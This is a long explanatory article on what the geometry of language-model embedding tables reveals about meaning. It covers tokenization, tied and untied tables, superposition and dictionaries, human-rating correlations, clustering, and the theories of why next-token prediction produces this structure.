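# Token Embeddings and Latent Concept Dictionaries in Language Models: What the Geometry of the Input Layer Reveals About Stored Meaning

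## What is a token embedding matrix, and what would a richer dictionary be?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how likely each token on a fixed list is to come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, or single characters. Because a network can only do arithmetic, it first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (often several thousand) learned in training. The input embedding matrix, or E, is the table of these vectors, with one row per token.

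E is the easiest place to look for meaning inside a model, because every row has a label that a person can read. But E has a row for "the" and none for "Neil Young", and models can still answer questions about Neil Young, so that information must be stored somewhere in the network. Researchers increasingly look for it in the vectors that later layers compute, which may represent many more words, names and concepts than the token list contains. These would form a second dictionary, though nobody has a list of its entries.

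### One word through a model

Before Llama-2-7b, a model that Meta released in 2023, can process a word such as "northeastern", a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Llama 2 uses byte-pair encoding, which *Large Language Models* (2026) describes as repeatedly finding a pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs often and merging it into a new symbol, which is added to the list of tokens. For example, replacing ab with d shortens abcababc to dcddc, and then replacing dc with e shortens it to ede. On a large collection of text, this procedure produces a token for each common word and leaves rarer words in pieces. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the length of the resulting list as 32k tokens, and *Baichuan 2* (2023) gives the exact figure of 32,000.

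*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) shows that the word "northeastern", which is not in the tokenizer's vocabulary, is split into _n, ort, he and astern (the underscore marks a preceding space). None of these tokens is "north" or "east". Capitalization can also change the split. "Hawaii" becomes _Hawai and i, while "hawaii" becomes _ha, w, ai and i.

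The network then looks up four rows of E. Llama-2-7b has 32 layers and a width of 4,096 (*Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?*, 2023), so each row has 4,096 entries and E holds 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, about 131 million. Llama 2 largely keeps the architecture of the first-generation LLaMA, whose model of the same width and depth has 6.7 billion parameters (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, *LLaMA*, 2023). E therefore holds roughly 2% of the model's parameters.

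The lookup ignores context, so the row for astern is identical in every sentence. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) stress in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* that the entries of E are weights, which stay the same whatever the input text. What the row encodes depends on the training text that contained astern, because a row gets no training signal from a batch that lacks its token, as Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) explain in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*. If astern occurs mostly at the end of compass words, its row may well come to encode something about compass directions. The training procedure doesn't guarantee this, though, and a fragment that occurs in hundreds of unrelated words has no single meaning to encode.

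From here on the vectors change. The vector that the model holds at one token position after a given layer is the hidden state. Each layer computes an update from the hidden states at this position and earlier ones, and adds it to what was there:

h(next layer) = h(this layer) + update

Researchers also call it the residual stream because the layers add to a running total. The model can draw on all four pieces of "northeastern" only at the position of the last piece, "astern", where the early layers appear to assemble them into one representation of the word, a process called detokenization.

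After the last layer a second table takes over, the unembedding matrix, or U. It too has one vector per token. The score for a token is the dot product of the final hidden state with that token's vector: multiply matching entries and add up the results. An exponential formula, the softmax, then turns the 32,000 scores into probabilities:

P(token y) = exp(h · u_y) / Σ_z exp(h · u_z)

A dot product grows with the lengths of both vectors. Dividing it by the two lengths leaves the cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness in this field:

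cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. For instance, (1, 0) and (3, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors are nearly always close to a right angle, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/64, positive or negative.

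### Tied and untied tables

E and U each hold one vector per token, of the same length, so a model can use a single table for both. Models that do this are called tied, and those with two separate tables are untied. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended tying because it improved the predictions of several language models of the time. Tying also saves space, especially in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, calculate that the two tables make up 73.4% of the parameters in the smallest model of the open Pythia family (70 million parameters) and 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Current practice varies. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied.

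Whether E and U share one table matters to anyone who wants to read meaning from it, because a row of E has to be useful input to the first layer, while a vector in U has to separate the right next token from its rivals. To see which job shapes a shared table, Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied training run of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Separately trained tables have no common coordinate system, so they first fitted a linear map from one table to the other, then averaged the cosine similarity between each token's two vectors. The tied table scored 0.719 against the untied U but only 0.525 against the untied E. The untied E and U scored 0.574 against each other, so even within one model the two tables arrange the vocabulary rather differently.

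Their explanation is that U sits next to the training objective. In the first thousand steps of a tied run, about 70% of the training signal reached the shared table from the output side. When they multiplied the input side's signal by five, the table's similarity to E rose only slightly after 10,000 steps, from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to U fell from 0.384 to 0.369. They did one run per setting, and the two original OLMo runs used different versions of the training data. However, a second pair of models (GPT-Neo and Pythia) shows the same resemblance to U, so it is hard to dismiss.

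So two papers on "embeddings" may describe different objects. Kozlowski and colleagues take their main results from Gemma-3, where the table they study is also the output table and is probably shaped mostly by that role. Papadimitriou and Prince use Pythia and OLMo models that have separate E and U matrices, and they measure both.

### Directions

Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives an arrow from "man" to "woman". If the arrow from "king" to "queen" is nearly the same, the space has a direction that tracks gender, and adding it to the vectors for other male words should give vectors close to those for their female counterparts. Kozlowski and colleagues build more robust directions from ten pairs of antonyms. For the scale from cruel to kind, they subtract one vector in each pair from the other, scale each difference to length one, and take the mean. A word's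 place on the scale is the cosine similarity between its vector and that mean.

The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. In the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) popularised in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network represents features of its input as directions, and a vector in which several features are present is their weighted sum:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

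Here w₁ is the direction for the first feature and x₁ is how strongly that feature is present. Detecting a feature in a text may take a lot of non-linear computation, but the hypothesis concerns only the last step, from the features to the vector.

How much of this is true depends on which version of the linear representation hypothesis is meant. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version is false as stated, because some models place the days of the week on a circle, for example. Many cases support the weak version, but it is so loose that it is hard to see what would refute it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but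 a family".

Results can also depend on how the researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes (simple classifiers that take a hidden state as input) identified whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead classified the piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the model had encoded the information linearly, but by player rather than by color. Conversely, a high score on one test may not hold on a larger one. GloVe-type word vectors scored 75% on one set of analogy questions and below 30% on a larger set.

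Another version helps separate three claims that are easily confused in this literature: that a structure exists, that it carries meaning, and that the model uses it. According to the survey, Park and colleagues ask whether the differences between paired words lie in a common subspace, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector to the representation changes the concept. They prove that these three properties coincide under a suitable way of measuring angles and lengths, but only for the last hidden state, directly before U. For every earlier layer, and for E, a pattern in the vectors does not prove that the model uses it.

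### More directions than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If each concept needed its own such direction, a hidden state could distinguish only about 4,000 concepts, far fewer than the number of words in English. Letting the directions overlap slightly makes it possible to represent more concepts, as long as only a few are present at a time.

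We can show how in two dimensions, using three directions 120 degrees apart: a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87). We read a vector by taking its dot product with each direction and setting negative results to zero.

| Concepts present | Resulting vector | Dot products with a, b, c | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
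| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The reading is perfect when only one concept is present. With two, it picks out the right ones at half strength, and with three, the information is lost. This is superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, which causes some interference between them.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn the arrangement on their own. They trained a network to represent five artificial features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and varied how often each feature occurred. When features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. High-dimensional spaces have room for far more features, because the number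 of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adds that frequent and important features tend to get the cleaner directions and rare ones to share directions.

Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far results on toy networks carry over to real ones. Kozlowski and colleagues object that descriptions of superposition tend to treat overlap as an accident of packing, when related concepts may overlap because they are related. That overlap could let a model generalise from one concept to the other, and an overlap between "soft" and "kind", for example, would then be part of their meaning.

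A dictionary is a set of directions that can be used to rebuild hidden states, each as a weighted sum of a few directions. It is overcomplete if it has more entries than dimensions. In an overcomplete dictionary, different sums can give the same vector, so the vector alone doesn't determine which concepts went into it. In the plane above, for example, a + b and 2a + 2b + c are the same vector because a + b + c is zero. The usual remedy is to choose the sum with the fewest entries and no negative strengths, which here is a + b. This is right only if each hidden state really contains just a few concepts.

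E has 32,000 rows and 4,096 dimensions, or nearly eight rows per dimension, so it is already overcomplete in the numerical sense. A richer dictionary would have to provide something that these rows do not.

### Three forms of the hypothesis

One candidate is an inner lexicon, a store of words, names and fixed phrases that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. Feucht and colleagues call this an "implicit vocabulary". They argue that the meaning of "patrolling" does not follow from "pat" and "rolling", nor that of "break a leg" from "break" and "leg", so a model that handles them correctly must somehow have stored them as units. The entries would be strings, which one could in principle list. They would also depend on the tokenizer, because a word that already has its own row in E does not need to be assembled from several tokens. Llama-3-8b has 128,000 tokens, which leaves room for more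 such words than Llama-2-7b's 32,000.

Another possibility is a dictionary with no more entries than the tokenizer's vocabulary, but with a new function for each entry. The middle layers might contain a direction for each token, distinct from that token's vectors in E and U, that represents the associated concept even when the word is nowhere in the text. The oldest tool for investigating this is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by U, as if the state came from the last layer, and shows which tokens score highest. This method assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the final layer, which is often false. A later variant, the tuned lens, therefore learns a correction for each layer, and the J-lens interprets a hidden state by its average effect on the tokens the model later produces.

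The most ambitious form posits a much larger set of features, many of which have no single-word name. The main evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn an overcomplete dictionary from a model's hidden states. *LLMs and Beyond* describes the picture they suggest, in which each hidden vector breaks down into dozens of weighted components from a set of millions. The best-known feature, which researchers at Anthropic found in their model Claude 3 Sonnet, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it steers the model's text towards the bridge. That feature would also fit in an inner lexicon, but the same model's feature for security vulnerabilities in code would not.

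Evidence for one form of dictionary is weak evidence for the others. A model could store "northeastern" as a unit but have no feature for insecure code, or have a direction for every token but no stored phrases. Evidence for the large feature set is also harder to interpret, because sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that hidden states are sparse sums of directions. Training one produces a dictionary whether or not the model has one, so the result is little evidence of a dictionary in the model until someone tests its entries against the model's behaviour.

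## What meaning can be read from the input embeddings?

Researchers were reading meaning from word vectors before large language models existed. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a small network that learns one vector per word by predicting which words occur near each other. It made famous the finding that king − man + woman gives a point close to queen. GloVe, released in 2014, learned vectors with similar properties from counts of how often words occur together.

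The rows of E contain a good deal of meaning, although in principle they could be little more than arbitrary labels, with the later layers supplying all the meaning. *Aligned at the Start* (Khatir, Kabra and Reddy, 2024) stresses that these rows are only the input to a much larger network, whereas word2vec and GloVe vectors were the end product of training.

### Human ratings and dictionaries

Kozlowski and colleagues started from a finding of 1950s psychology. When people rate words on many scales, such as soft–hard or kind–cruel, the ratings overlap so much that three underlying scales reproduce them with little loss: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (moving or still). To look for the same pattern in embeddings, the researchers used a survey in which 1,750 Americans had rated words, with about 24 people rating each word on each scale. They kept 28 scales and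 the 301 words that are single tokens, and used each scale's pair of antonyms to build a direction in the embedding space.

In Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, a word's position along a direction correlated with its human rating at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 gave moderately weaker results. The scales also relate to one another much as they do for people. Across the 378 pairs of scales, the strength of the link between two scales in the 12-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.82 with its strength in the survey. Three components captured 40–55% of the variation across the 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales were unrelated. The first component runs from bad to good, as in the survey, and the third is roughly activity. The second runs from words like "plain" and "slow" to words like "spicy" and "charming". Kozlowski and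 colleagues call it vibrancy, and it doesn't match potency.

They also tried whitening the table, which removes the correlations between its dimensions. Agreement with the human ratings fell by about 20%, so at least some of the overlap between directions carries meaning.

To test whether the model uses this structure, they moved the embedding row for a word such as "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35% of the row's length, then restored the original length. When they asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or with "cruel", the edit shifted the answer towards "kind". Across all pairs of scales, such side effects grew with the cosine similarity between the two scales' directions, reaching about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model.

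In Gemma-3 the edited row also serves as an output vector, but the effect must have come through the input, because the researchers measured the probability of "kind" relative to "cruel", which does not depend on the output vector for "winter". Another explanation is harder to rule out. The researchers built the directions from the same antonyms that the model then had to choose between, so the edited "winter" may just resemble the token "kind" a little, and the model may in effect be repeating what it has just read.

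With antonym scales, a researcher can only confirm patterns they thought of in advance. Papadimitriou and Prince instead compared whole sets of distances. They ranked pairs of words by the distance between their rows and by an outside standard, such as human similarity ratings, then correlated the two rankings. They did this separately for E and U at 339 training checkpoints, 153 from Pythia-12B and 186 from OLMo-7B.

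The match with human similarity ratings reached roughly its final level within 10,000 training steps, while Pythia's full training ran for more than 140,000. The test for grammar was whether words with the same part of speech, dictionary tags or verb class were closer together than other words. These correlations were weaker, as expected with such crude yes-or-no groupings. In Pythia they peaked about 15% of the way through training, then settled slightly lower. In OLMo the part-of-speech correlation kept rising, and nobody has explained why. The results for U were similar to those for E.

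The rows keep moving long after that. Throughout training, words of similar frequency rank move closer together, so distances increasingly reflect frequency. The pairs that moved closest together in the last 85% of Pythia's training were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals, which suggests that the model was still learning what those words mean. Each row starts as random numbers, and traces of them can survive training. Among the 1,000 most common words, only the top 100 lost all resemblance to their starting arrangement. Part of a rare word's row may therefore be leftover noise. Frequency is also hard to separate from grammar in these results, because the most common words are mostly function words such as "the" and "of".

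### Neighbourhoods in the table

Khatir and colleagues used an algorithm to group the tokens without an outside standard, then looked at what the groups contained. They linked each row of E to its k nearest neighbours by cosine distance, adjusting each link's weight for how crowded that part of the space is. They then ran Louvain community detection, which finds groups with more links inside them than a random network would have. They started with k = 100 and repeated the procedure inside each group with smaller values of k to get finer divisions. ALBERT, a 2019 model with 30,000 tokens, went from 8 groups at k = 100 to 1,058 at k = 50 and 8,626 at k = 6. Llama-3, with 128,256 tokens, went from 7 groups to 844 to 32,535.

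Many of the groups are easy to recognise, such as first names, surnames, places by country, car brands, currencies, years and percentages. For names and places in ALBERT, the researchers checked membership against public databases and found an average precision of 0.81 at k = 75 and 0.76 at both k = 50 and k = 25. Matches are easier to get because the databases are large and the same name can appear under several countries.

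Some groups also have an internal order. Khatir and colleagues asked how often a number is among the three nearest neighbours of both the number before it and the number after it. This held for 96% of the years between 1816 and 2021, 89% of the numbers up to 100 and 71% of those between 300 and 400. (They also report a stricter score using only the single nearest neighbour, with values up to 0.86. Under their definition that score could not exceed about one half, since a number has only one nearest neighbour to give, so it must measure something else.)

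Their test of whether models use these groups is less convincing. They replaced the embeddings of Indian and Pakistani names in ALBERT and T5 with random draws around the group's average, trained the models further to label parts of speech, and measured ethnic bias in question answering. The fairness score rose from 0.24–0.28 to 0.72–0.76. But the scores before and after add up to 1 for every model, which suggests that they compare the two versions of a model with each other rather than measure how biased each one is. Part-of-speech accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. The group's average may therefore be enough for a model to treat "Sharma" as a name, although the extra training could also have restored the accuracy.

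Token neighbourhoods can differ a lot between models, even when both have learned from text in many languages. XLM-RoBERTa's input embeddings are grouped mostly by writing system, while mT5's are grouped mostly by meaning. Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023), in *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, found that a linear classifier using XLM-RoBERTa's input embeddings could tell writing systems apart with 99.2% accuracy on average. In mT5, a token's 50 nearest neighbours came from 7.6 writing systems on average and were often translations of it.

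Not every token has a meaningful neighbourhood. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, a separate paper from the survey on linear representations, tried to measure this with the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the points around a token spread out. They took a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted how many principal components it takes to account for 95% of their variation. These are some of their results for GPT2-medium, a tied model:

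| Token | Intrinsic dimension | Some nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 56 | 508 | 57, 58, 54, 55 |
| 2018 | 588 | 2019, 2017, 2020 |
| Nissan | 599 | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota |
| conspiring | 619 | plotting, suspic, challeng |
| acial | 626 | racial, acebook, aces |
| oit | 635 | Ire, mathemat, yip |

Judging by eye from the lists, tokens with low values tend to have neighbours that belong together, while word fragments with high values don't. Lee and colleagues conclude that the embeddings lie on a lower-dimensional surface, since all the values are well below the model's 1,024 dimensions. However, the same procedure gave 611 for points drawn at random from a cloud with no structure, so most of the shortfall comes from the method. Only the differences between tokens are informative, and the value for "Nissan" differs from that of a random point by 2%.

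### Similar arrangements in different models

If the geometry comes from the language rather than from accidents of one training run, different models should have similar geometry. Lee and colleagues tested this within the GPT2, Llama3 and Gemma2 families. They drew 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine similarity of every pair in each model, and correlated the results between models. Most correlations were high, even between models of different widths, though Gemma2 was an exception. Models in the same family probably share much of their training data, so they don't provide independent evidence.

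The larger Llama3 models have separate input (E) and output (U) embeddings, and the agreement between models held only for U. The overall layout of E differed from model to model. Smaller-scale structure was more stable. When Lee and colleagues rebuilt each vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, the weights for most tokens were similar across models, including in Llama3's E.

Khatir and colleagues' counts of shared neighbours in E fit this. Llama3-70B and Llama3-1B shared 57% of a token's three nearest neighbours but only 31% of its fifty nearest. ALBERT and a small Llama3 model differ in architecture and training objective, yet the overlap was still 55% for the nearest three among the tokens they share. For two random tables it would be close to zero. A word's closest neighbours therefore seem to be fairly predictable from the language, while its distance to the rest of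 the vocabulary seems to depend more on the model.

Lee and colleagues also used the agreement in U to transfer steering vectors between models. Researchers add a steering vector to a model's hidden states to make some behaviour more or less likely. It normally works only in the model it came from, because other models have different coordinates and often a different width. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map from one model's output vectors for 100,000 tokens to another's, then applied the map to the steering vector. They transferred vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, refusal and preferring immediate rewards from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama3 models to the 8-billion one. In most cases the transferred vector changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions in much the same way as a vector made for that model.

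The token tables also help explain what the steering vectors do. The tokens whose output vectors are closest to the steering vector for immediate rewards include "straightforward" and "simpler". The tokens closest to the reverse of that vector, taken from a later layer, include "wait". All of this is evidence about U and the hidden states, and it doesn't show that a steering vector has any counterpart in a separate E.

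### Why predicting the next word produces this geometry

A language model learns only to predict the next token, and nobody tells it that "king" and "queen" are both royal, so any structure must come from patterns in which words follow which texts. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) represent these patterns as a table with a row for every word and a column for every context, meaning a stretch of text that comes before a word. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and 0 if it never does. They centre the table by subtracting each column's average. Under certain assumptions, the model learns a factorisation of the centred table without ever building the table, which means that multiplying its word vectors and context vectors together gives a good approximation to the centred table, up to scale.

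The factorisation in question is the singular value decomposition, which writes a table T as a sum of simple patterns:

T = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern has a list of word scores (a), a list of context weights (b) and a singular value (σ) that measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. A word's vector contains its score from each pattern, multiplied by the square root of that pattern's σ. The whole space may also be rotated.

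This example uses four words and four contexts. The context "throne" stands for texts like "On the throne sat the", and "street" stands for texts like "Across the street walked the". The other two contexts stand for texts like "He is a" and "She is a".

| Word | throne | street | he | she | After centring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| king | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (½, −½, ½, −½) |
| queen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (½, −½, −½, ½) |
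| man | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (−½, ½, ½, −½) |
| woman | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (−½, ½, −½, ½) |

Every column has an average of ½, so centring turns each 1 into ½ and each 0 into −½. The throne and street columns are now exact opposites, and a single direction, (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, captures both. We can call it royalty. The he and she columns are opposites too, which gives a second direction, (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2, for gender. Nothing is left over, so two numbers describe each word completely:

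| Word | Royalty | Gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| king | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| queen | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| man | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| woman | −0.71 | −0.71 |

The analogy now follows by arithmetic. For royalty, king − man + woman is 0.71 + 0.71 − 0.71 = 0.71, and for gender it is 0.71 − 0.71 − 0.71 = −0.71. That is exactly the vector for queen. (Zhao and Thrampoulidis divide each singular value evenly between words and contexts, which would shrink every 0.71 to 0.59 and leave the arrangement as it is.)

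The names of the two axes are our choice, however. Both singular values equal √2, and when singular values tie, any rotation of the axes is an equally good solution. One axis could run from king to woman and the other from queen to man, and neither would have an obvious name. The analogy would still work, because it depends on the positions of the words, not the axes. Adding one more royal context, such as "The crown belongs to the", breaks the tie by raising the singular value for royalty to √3, which makes royalty the first axis.

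Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that patterns with larger singular values also emerge earlier in training, after a time inversely proportional to the singular value. They prove this only for a simpler loss function than the one language models use, but a small transformer trained on sentences about organisms behaved as they predicted. It separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data and learned finer distinctions, such as which organisms live in water, between the 40th and the 200th. This may partly explain why Papadimitriou and Prince saw broad similarity appear early and rare technical nouns settle late.

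In real text, "king" and "queen" differ in more than gender, partly because "king" is a common surname and "queen" is not. When Zhao and Thrampoulidis decomposed tables built from real text, with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts, most individual axes had no clear meaning. When they combined the signs of the first five to seven axes, they found separate groups for past-tense verbs, proper names, months, and numbers. They found similar groups in GPT-2's shared table.

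The theory makes some strong assumptions. It treats every context vector as free to take any value, whereas a real model has to compute it from the text with shared weights. It describes training in the limit, where vectors grow without bound and only their directions converge. It also requires at least as many dimensions as the centred table has independent patterns, which is certain only if the dimension is at least the size of the vocabulary. Llama-2-7b, like most current models, has far fewer dimensions than tokens. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suspect that a model with too few dimensions keeps the patterns with the largest singular values. A test on synthetic data supported this, but they have not proved it.

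In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) ask why a yes-or-no concept such as gender should have the same direction for every pair of words that differ only in that concept. They assume that each word corresponds to one combination of such concepts, and that a text determines some of the next word's concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not its gender.

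The first part of their answer comes straight from the softmax formula. Dividing the probability of "king" by that of "queen" cancels the denominator, which leaves

log [P(king) / P(queen)] = h · (u_king − u_queen)

where h is the final hidden state and u_king and u_queen are the words' vectors in U. Suppose that male and female words have the same odds among rulers as among ordinary people, in every text that leaves gender open. Then h · (u_king − u_queen) equals h · (u_man − u_woman) for all those texts, and the two differences must be identical in every direction that the texts' hidden states cover. This is tidy, but the condition is unrealistic. Kings outnumber queens in most history books by much more than men outnumber women.

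The second part doesn't need equal odds. After "She is a", the probability of "king" should be almost zero, which requires a very large dot product between the hidden state and u_queen − u_king. Training therefore makes the vectors grow. As they grow, gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model's weights, tends to turn u_queen − u_king towards the direction that separates the "he" texts from the "she" texts by the widest margin. The difference u_woman − u_man has to separate the same texts, so it turns towards the same direction. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified training problem with only two contexts, each of which fixes the concept to a different value. In simulations with three to seven concepts and all possible contexts, the differences for one concept were almost parallel, with average cosine similarities of at least 0.97.

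Their theory also predicts that a concept has matching directions in the hidden states and in U. In LLaMA-2, they averaged the difference between the hidden states for French sentences and for their Spanish translations. Of 27 concepts measured from pairs of tokens, French versus Spanish matched this difference best, as predicted, but the similarity was much lower than in the simulations.

Both theories are about U and the hidden state just before it, even where the papers say "embeddings", so they cover E only in tied models. They don't explain why the rows of a separate E correlate with human ratings about as well as those of U do. A plausible explanation, which neither paper proves, is that words that follow similar texts also tend to come before similar texts, so similar input vectors for them help the model predict what comes next.

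### Why opposites are close together

If shared contexts determine which words are close, then close words need not have the same meaning. In the four-word example, king and queen are at right angles only because the vocabulary is so small. Adding thousands of words that follow none of the four contexts would bring the column averages close to zero and raise the cosine similarity of king and queen to about 0.5, making them close neighbours despite being opposites in gender.

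The same goes for "hot" and "cold". Either word can follow "The water was too", and most text that can precede one can precede the other. Only a minority of contexts, such as "She burned her tongue because the soup was", fit only one of them. "Hot" and "cold" are therefore much closer to each other than either is to "Tuesday".

Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, measured the similarity of 231 pairs of antonyms in the input embeddings of 11 models, mostly older ones such as BERT and GPT-2. Each model's whole-word tokens were divided into 40 clusters. Pairs in the same cluster had cosine similarities of 0.65–0.75, and pairs split between clusters had 0.40–0.50. This only weakly supports the idea that antonyms are close because they share a subject. Clustering algorithms group nearby points, so pairs within a cluster would be closer whatever the reason.

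Papadimitriou and Prince provide better evidence by comparing embedding distances with human ratings of similarity and relatedness. "Car" and "truck" are similar, while "car" and "road" are related but quite different things. In the trained Pythia model, distances in the embedding table correlated at 0.56 with similarity ratings and at only 0.21 with relatedness ratings. For GloVe, which learns from words that occur near each other, the figures were 0.59 and 0.50. Next-token prediction thus seems to bring together words that could replace each other in a sentence, as "truck" could replace "car" and "road" usually could not. Antonyms can replace each other as easily as synonyms can, so a list of nearest neighbours won't separate the two. Showing how they differ takes a direction such as those of Kozlowski and colleagues, with "hot" towards one end and "cold" towards the other.

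## What can the geometry of the input embeddings not tell us?

Two rows of E can be close together for reasons that have nothing to do with meaning, and the simplest of these is chance.

### How similar are random vectors?

Even in a 4,096-dimensional embedding table with no structure, a typical token would have a neighbour at a cosine similarity of about 0.07. The similarities of random pairs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. But a token's nearest neighbour is the most similar token in the whole vocabulary, and the largest of N draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. For N = 100,000 that is 4.8 standard deviations, or a cosine similarity of 0.075. The formula gives a slightly high estimate at this size. *LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about generating text by removing noise from embeddings,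 gives 4.44 standard deviations for 130,067 candidates, which is a similarity of 0.069.

Jia and colleagues also measured the input embeddings of eight recent models. They sampled 4,096 tokens from each and compared every one with the rest of the vocabulary. These four models include the highest and lowest averages they found:

| Table | Average over all pairs | Average for the nearest neighbour | Neighbours above 0.3, per token |
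| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random directions, width 4,096 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.23 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.016 | 0.34 | 1.8 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0.030 | 0.43 | 5.0 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.49 | 12.3 |

(Chance similarities are larger in narrower models, but even at a width of 2,048 the nearest random neighbour would be at only about 0.10.)

The average similarities look almost random because nearly all pairs of tokens are unrelated. In a vocabulary of 130,000, twelve neighbours with a similarity of 0.5 raise a token's average by less than 0.0001. The structure is all in a handful of neighbours per token, so it doesn't show up in the average.

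The lowest average, 0.016, happens to equal the standard deviation for random directions. The average over hundreds of millions of random pairs would be zero to several decimal places, so even 0.016 means that the rows lean slightly in a common direction. If they all lean equally, the shared part is √0.016, or about 13%, of each row's length.

The lean is much stronger in older models. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, computed the average cosine similarity over all token pairs for 13 models and found values from 0.02 in RoBERTa-base to 0.53 in DistilBERT. In GPT-2 the average is 0.27, and about a quarter of all pairs exceed 0.3, a similarity that would be unusually high in Qwen3-8B. A cosine similarity therefore means little without the average for that model. For example, Korun reported similarities of 0.40–0.50 for antonyms in different clusters, but these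 may be no higher than the average for arbitrary pairs in some of the models. That average is 0.44 in the uncased BERT-base.

Random directions are also a weak baseline. Comparing against them can show that a token's nearest neighbours are closer than chance would make them, but the cause might be shared meaning, shared spelling or similar frequency. A stricter null model leaves the embeddings in place, shuffles the token labels, preferably only among tokens of similar frequency, and repeats the analysis. If a group of car brands appears with the real labels but not with the shuffled ones, neither frequency nor the shape of the point cloud can explain it. Spelling could still explain some groups, such as years, so it needs a separate control.

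### Is the table a smooth surface?

Many methods for analysing embeddings assume that the rows lie close to a manifold, a smooth surface with the same number of dimensions everywhere. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold, but a figure of eight is not a manifold because it doesn't look like a line where it crosses itself. Programs that draw maps of embeddings, such as UMAP, fit a smooth surface to the data even when the data don't lie near one.

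Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested the assumption at every token. Their test starts by counting how many tokens lie within a distance r of the chosen one, for larger and larger r. If the tokens were spread evenly along a line, doubling r would double the count. On a flat sheet it would multiply the count by four, and in d dimensions by 2 to the power of d. So the count grows as r to the power of d, which gives

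log(count) = d × log(r) + constant

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line whose slope is the dimension. A bend in the line means that the dimension changes with distance, and if the bend is statistically significant, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis.

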